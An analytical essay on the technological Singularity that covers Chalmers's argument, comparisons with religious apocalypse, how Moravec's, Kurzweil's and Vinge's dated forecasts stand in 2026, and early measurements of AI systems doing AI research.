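Few philosophers paid attention to the Singularity until David Chalmers, who had answered Searle's story about the patient with chips in his brain, spoke about it at the 2009 Summit. He published his argument the next year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. The argument is short:

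1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their abilities to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades and allowed "before long" to mean centuries.

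Chalmers's main argument for **Premise 1** was that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy its workings in a computer, and that such a copy would be intelligent. He also argued that unguided evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should be able to do it too. Searle's doubts about consciousness do not affect this premise, because Chalmers needed only intelligent behavior. Penrose challenges the premise because he believes that brains do something no computer can imitate.

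**Premise 2** depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers said that the method must be extendible, which means that people can improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because parents can produce a child with human-level intelligence without learning how to produce a superhuman one. Copying a brain is the best support for the first premise, but it might have the same weakness, so it does little to support the second. Chalmers recognized this and thought other methods, such as machine learning or artificial evolution, were more promising. The success of trained networks supports his view, because their developers have repeatedly obtained better systems by enlarging the network and giving it more data and computing power.

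**Premise 3** is Good's explosion. It requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence, an assumption that Good left unstated and Chalmers made explicit. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, the machines pass a hundred times their starting level at the 49th improvement. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 and so on, they never get more than about 21 percent above that level. The best reason to doubt the assumption is the falling research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured, though their data come from human researchers.

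Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines become faster without becoming more intelligent. Either could happen without the other. Yudkowsky's halving intervals describe a speed explosion.

Chalmers's argument supports the core claim of the intelligence explosion but gives almost no support to Kurzweil's dates. It does not use Moore's law, and its conclusion would still be true even if AI++ arrived in 2300. The defeaters weaken the conclusion further, since a permanent ban on the research would not contradict it. But for philosophers the argument was a great improvement on the older literature, because critics could say exactly which premise they thought was wrong. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a large collection of replies, including Broderick's article on the idea's background in science fiction, and Chalmers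 answered them.

### The comparison with religion

In some forms of Protestant Christianity, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes living believers up to heaven. In *Singularity-worship* (Forste, 1996), an unhappy member of the Extropians' list wrote "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity", and complained that nobody agreed on what it was, when it would come or whether it would be good. Ken MacLeod used a similar joke in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, and science fiction writers soon treated "the Rapture of the nerds" as a standard description. In 2012 James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel chose the title *Digital Rapture* for an anthology that includes Vinge's 1993 paper. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens by mentioning Yudkowsky alongside a leading geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the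 dead.

The first critics shared most of the Extropians' hopes. Sandberg, whom Forste quotes, expected a posthuman future but thought the Singularity had no more real support than Marxism's inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked for a well-researched paper on it. Hara Ra (1996) remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned Yudkowsky's messages into theology. This was a fair comment on Yudkowsky's argument that the Powers would be ethical, which inferred the goodness of unseen beings from their intelligence alone.

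Yudkowsky (1996) answered that his views came from experience rather than from the tradition of the Apocalypse. He had read people more intelligent than himself, especially Hofstadter, and found their work almost impossible to grasp fully. He also denied that the idea made people passive, since he wanted them to start building superhuman minds at once. Another member, Peter McCluskey, agreed that the idea was a powerful motive, because he thought a more sudden change would make it easier for one person to make the difference between a friendly future and a hostile one. Sandberg (1996) guessed that 95 percent of people would instead leave such a frightening responsibility to others. Neither McCluskey nor Sandberg had any data, and both may have been right, since a movement needs only a few active members.

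Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), where he found the same pattern in the popular works of Moravec and Kurzweil as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both groups of writers divide the world into good and bad, feel alienated from the present world, and expect a perfect new one soon, in which the faithful receive better bodies. In Moravec's version, the perishable brain is the evil, cyberspace is the new world and mind transfer provides the body. Geraci also visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and he argued that such promises bring researchers prestige and funding. His pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely but Vinge much less well, because Vinge did not promise anyone a place in the new world.

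Two articles in a 2012 issue of *Zygon*, a journal about religion and science, broadened the discussion to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) argued that transhumanists give technology itself religious significance. Hughes (2012), who directed an institute sympathetic to the movement, wrote that people have imagined radically better lives for as long as they have been capable of abstract thought. If so, any ambitious plan to end disease or death will resemble a religious hope, whether or not the plan can work.

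A belief's resemblance to religion does not show that it is false. Astronomers have good grounds for predicting that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even though this resembles many prophecies of a final fire. Likewise, the truth of Chalmers's premises does not depend on what anyone hopes to gain from them. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2007, when he added a mocking fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", for people who had heard none of the three arguments and dismissed the subject as geek religion.

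The comparison can still show that some evidence is weaker than it looks. People who are afraid of dying have a strong motive to believe that machines will soon save them, so the enthusiasm of the Singularity's supporters is poor evidence that it is coming. The same motive might affect a forecaster's choice of dates. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, and he has written at length about the diet and supplements he hopes will keep him alive until then. His possible bias is a good reason for critics to check his calculations with extra care, but not to dismiss them unchecked.

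## How the dated forecasts stand in 2026

Many of the forecast dates have passed. The forecasts cover the price of computing power, the technologies people would use, and the arrival of human-level or superhuman intelligence. An author can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, so an overall score means little.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s, or by about 2030 in his 2004 version. Kurzweil predicted that the same money would buy 10^16 calculations per second between 2020 and 2025. The cheapest way to buy that much arithmetic is a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations at once and that AI developers use to train and run their systems.

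The result depends on how precise the calculations are. A 32-bit number has about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit precision and the theoretical peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. Neural nets often work nearly as well at lower precision, and chips run much faster that way. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil specified a precision, and the brain's signals are noisy, so speeds at lower precision are also a fair test of their forecasts.

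NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 21,760 cores for the company's top consumer graphics card, running at up to 2.41 billion cycles a second. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak at 32 bits is

21,760 × 2 × 2.41 × 10^9 = 1.05 × 10^14 calculations per second,

almost exactly Moravec's figure for a brain. The card launched at $1,999 in early 2025. By June 2026 the lowest American price was $3,899, according to Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* (2026).

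Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures chip performance in bit-operations, counting one calculation with 8-bit numbers as eight. The highest performance per dollar it lists is 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, for a Google chip called the TPU v6e. This equals 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000. Google mainly rents these chips out, so the price is partly an estimate.

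| Hardware and precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at launch price, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | About half | 190 times too low |
| RTX 5090 at June 2026 price, 32-bit | 2.7 × 10^13 | About a quarter | 370 times too low |
| TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 4.5 times as much | 22 times too low |
| RTX 5090 at June 2026 price, 4-bit | 8.6 × 10^14 | 8.6 times as much | 12 times too low |

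The last row uses NVIDIA's advertised speed for AI work, which assumes the chip works with very low-precision numbers and skips half the multiplications. All four rows leave out the rest of the computer.

Moravec's forecast has therefore held up well. Hardware has already passed his target at low precision and needs less than a fourfold gain to reach it at 32 bits. Adjusting for inflation also favors his forecast, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 when the RTX 5090 went on sale.

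Moravec's 1988 forecasts did even better. He expected a $10 million supercomputer with 10^13 instructions per second before 2010. In his 2004 history of his own predictions, he noted that Virginia Tech had reached that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. He also expected the same power for $1,000 by 2030. Ponce charted Epoch's data in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* and found a 2022 graphics card that offered about five times as much.

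Kurzweil's early hardware forecast was also good. According to Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, his 1999 book predicted that in 2009 a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second. A 2008 graphics card on Ponce's chart came within about 10 percent of that, after adjusting for inflation since 1999. But he expected a 20,000-fold gain by 2019, and even the best 2022 card on the chart fell short of that level by a factor of about 200 after the same adjustment.

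### The missing acceleration

Kurzweil's later dates failed because he expected the doubling time for computing power per dollar to keep shrinking. His formula implies a 220,000-fold gain between 2005 and 2023, with the doubling time falling from fourteen months to eleven. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts the actual gain at about 11,200-fold, a twentieth of the forecast, and the doubling time at about sixteen months.

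In 2010 Kurzweil still described the price of computing as following "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth". The 2024 book calls the growth exponential and shows it as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of the book, measured one doubling every 18.4 months over eighty years. That growth is impressive, but it is close to Moravec's assumption and gives little support to the claim that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially.

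Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year, or one doubling every 21 months. At that rate, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second in about 2041, starting from the RTX 5090's June 2026 price and 32-bit performance, or in about 2034, starting from the TPU's 8-bit figure.

Wccftech (2026) reported, however, that graphics card prices rose by nearly 15 percent between November 2025 and February 2026 because of a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centers were buying in huge quantities. Later in the year, The Next Web found one version of the RTX 5090 at $4,982 after a second round of increases. These increases complicate Kurzweil's premise that demand for computing speeds up progress, since demand can also raise prices in the short run, but they don't break a trend that has lasted eighty years. The shortage is also the opposite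 of Vinge's 2007 scenario, in which chips stop improving because nobody wants them.

Moravec's price forecast was good, but the $1,000 target mattered less than he expected because it did not determine when capable AI arrived. He thought no one would do serious AI work on machines that cost more than the people they might replace. Companies instead spent billions of dollars on data centers and spread the cost by training one large model for millions of customers to share.

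### Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) scored all the forecasts for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He rated a forecast "essentially correct" if the technology was only a few years away, because the book had made its predictions by decade.

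For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the same chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them, one of whom assessed every statement. They used a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for volunteer work, also rated the forecasts. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

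| Assessors | Forecast year | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% (including "essentially correct") | 2% (another 12% partially correct) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Just over half of all the ratings of the 2019 forecasts were plain "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, which they rated false. These described convincing virtual presence, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial touch that people would often prefer to real contact. The highest-rated statement was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Two of the failed forecasts, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true for a while in 2020, but because of a pandemic.

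### Why the scores differ

Leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap. Without the "essentially correct" forecasts, Kurzweil's score for himself falls from 86 to 78 percent, which is still almost twice what Armstrong's volunteers gave him.

A more important reason is how Kurzweil read his own predictions. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counted devices carried in shirt pockets or hung from belt loops as a success. For his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye, he counted equipment that a few military units used. To show that three-dimensional chips were common, he cited image sensors. Each reading is barely possible, but much weaker than what he seems to have meant at the time. In *Where will technology lead us?* (2002), he had said that by 2009 "computers will disappear", that glasses and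 contact lenses would write images onto the retina, and that visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world.

The assessors also divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote in one sentence that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, and in the next that local roads are still mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two forecasts, one false and one true, though the second took no foresight. A forecast that combines several statements is usually harder to get right. If it has three independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 34 percent.

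Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers might not have known about new products, or that Kurzweil might have overestimated how widespread they were. Both are plausible. Kurzweil also had a business reason to want a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Singularity University charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course, and that such ventures depended on the credibility of his vision.

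Nobody has a good baseline for these scores. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was far better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair, though a forecaster can raise his score with easy predictions. Armstrong later used the book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), written with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

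The failed forecasts are a problem for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns because he used it to predict not only computing prices but also when products would arrive. A commenter on the 2009 results noticed that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. In biology, for example, he expected in 2002 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it was about 79 in both 2012 and 2024. These failures are not evidence against Vinge's singularity, which does not depend on any particular consumer product.

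### Moravec's robots

Moravec expected robots like lizards by about 2010, like mice by 2020 and like monkeys by 2030. In 2003 he helped found Seegrid, a company that makes vehicles for factories and warehouses. In 2004 he estimated that their onboard computers performed about a billion operations per second, roughly the brainpower of a guppy. Such vehicles navigate by camera and carry loads, and robot vacuum cleaners get around houses, but no general-purpose household robot arrived in 2010 or 2020.

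Driverless taxis come closest to Moravec's third generation of robots because they predict what other road users will do before choosing their own path. They now carry passengers in several cities, but they can only drive. In late 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Robots in laboratories can do more, but nobody sells one that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make beef Stroganoff.

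Moravec's paradox has held up much better than his timetable. He wrote that it would be easier to make machines reason than to make them see and move, and language models can now write working programs while robots still have trouble with laundry. But he concluded that engineers should build robots with good perception first and add reasoning at the end. Developers instead trained reasoning systems on text, without bodies, and are now trying to use them to control robots. His fourth generation of robots, due in about 2040, may therefore be able to reason before it can use its hands as well as a monkey can.

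### Vinge's window and the Kapor bet

Vinge's thirty-year prediction failed in 2023, because no machine was superhuman in his sense by then. His wider range, from 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended. AI systems now beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they make mistakes that a competent person would not.

One of the signs Vinge proposed in 1998 has appeared. Developers now build the most powerful systems with methods that work but are not completely predictable. They choose a large neural net's design and training data but cannot say in advance everything it will do. This makes the software failure Vinge described less likely, though it doesn't show that superhuman intelligence will arrive by 2030.

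Kurzweil's date for human-level machines, 2029, is also the deadline of a bet. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. It was the first wager of the Long Now Foundation's Long Bets project. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity.

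The rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than those of most public Turing tests:

1. A committee chooses three human judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know.
2. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and all three foils for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total.
3. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
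4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils.

Even a computer that the judges could not tell from the people at all would fail the ranking by chance a little less than half the time. A good system would get more than one attempt, though, because a session has at least three trials and either man can call for a session before 2029.

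In 2014 the organizers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim the money, and according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) he expected a long period of doubtful claims. A more impressive result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a person chose the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Those conversations lasted only five minutes, and an expert judge with two hours could probably find weaknesses that the participants missed.

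Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win his bet. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance at 85 percent in October 2025. But the bet tests imitation, and Kurzweil himself points out that a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass, since instant answers to hard mathematical questions would give it away. Vinge's superhuman machine might therefore fail the test, and a machine that passes might be unable to design a better one.

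### The 2024 book

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps his predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity "around 2045." He has reason to feel vindicated about 2029. In a 2018 survey, AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060. By May 2022 the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was also 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. In July 2026 the site's forecast for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028.

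Other experts are far less convinced. In spring 2026, a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it comes this century. The survey used a very demanding definition, under which a machine had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

The definition of the Singularity changed more than the date did. In 2005 Kurzweil described it as a period of very fast change, but in 2024 he calls it an event in which people connect their brains to computers and multiply their computing power by millions. Smith, a blogger for *The Times of Israel*, compares the new "millions-fold" with a passage in the 2005 book about an expansion of intelligence "by a factor of trillions". *Will our children become cyborgs?* adds that Kurzweil cut his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16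 calculations per second to 10^14, Moravec's figure.

Both changes make 2045 easier to reach. In 2005 Kurzweil calculated that the computers built in that year alone would have a billion times the power of all human brains. His estimate assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. If it does, and computing power per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year from the 2026 price of the RTX 5090, the machines built in 2045 would equal about half of all human brains at 10^16 cps each. With 8-bit arithmetic and only 10^14 cps for a brain, they would equal about 900 times all human brains. That would still be an enormous change, but the calculation he used to choose 2045 no longer gives that date.

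The merger looks even further away. In 2002 Kurzweil expected billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries by 2029. Surgeons have put experimental electrodes into the brains of a few patients, mainly to help paralyzed people, but nobody has built anything like his nanobots. In the new book he expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to remote computers in the 2030s. If AI reaches human level in 2029 and this connection takes decades longer, the result will look more like Moravec's separate successors than Kurzweil's merger.

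### Machines that do AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, and 2026 is the first year with direct measurements of AI systems doing a substantial part of AI research. In a September index of its own work, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

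That is a large rise for six months, but it has not yet produced an intelligence explosion. In its system card (a safety and performance report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 74 percent, so the whole project would go at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Machines would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, and 90 percent to make it ten times as fast. This simple calculation leaves out the help that Claude gives with the rest of the work, but it shows why automating a large share of the research can bring only a modest gain in speed, and how quickly that could change as the share grows.

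Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His co-founder Jack Clark estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Leaders of these laboratories know more about their systems than outsiders do, but their companies benefit when investors believe them.

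Independent tests are less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. OpenAI's system needed human help in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), argued that OpenAI's models had hardly improved on real research tasks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural nets, says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

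Much of this evidence concerns AI doing research, but an intelligence explosion also requires that research to produce more capable AI. Epoch's general index of AI capabilities rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026 and did not clearly accelerate as machines took on more of the work. The index has no natural unit, so its steady rise does not prove that progress was steady, but it does not yet show the shrinking intervals in Yudkowsky's 1996 model.

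So far the evidence favors Vinge's soft takeoff over his hard one, in which the first superhuman machine might appear almost by accident and change the world within a month or two. Machines have taken over research tasks one kind at a time, and people have had time to measure the change and argue about it. Kurzweil expected machines to start redesigning themselves only after they reached human level in 2029, but they began helping with that work earlier, while they were still much worse than people at choosing which questions to ask.
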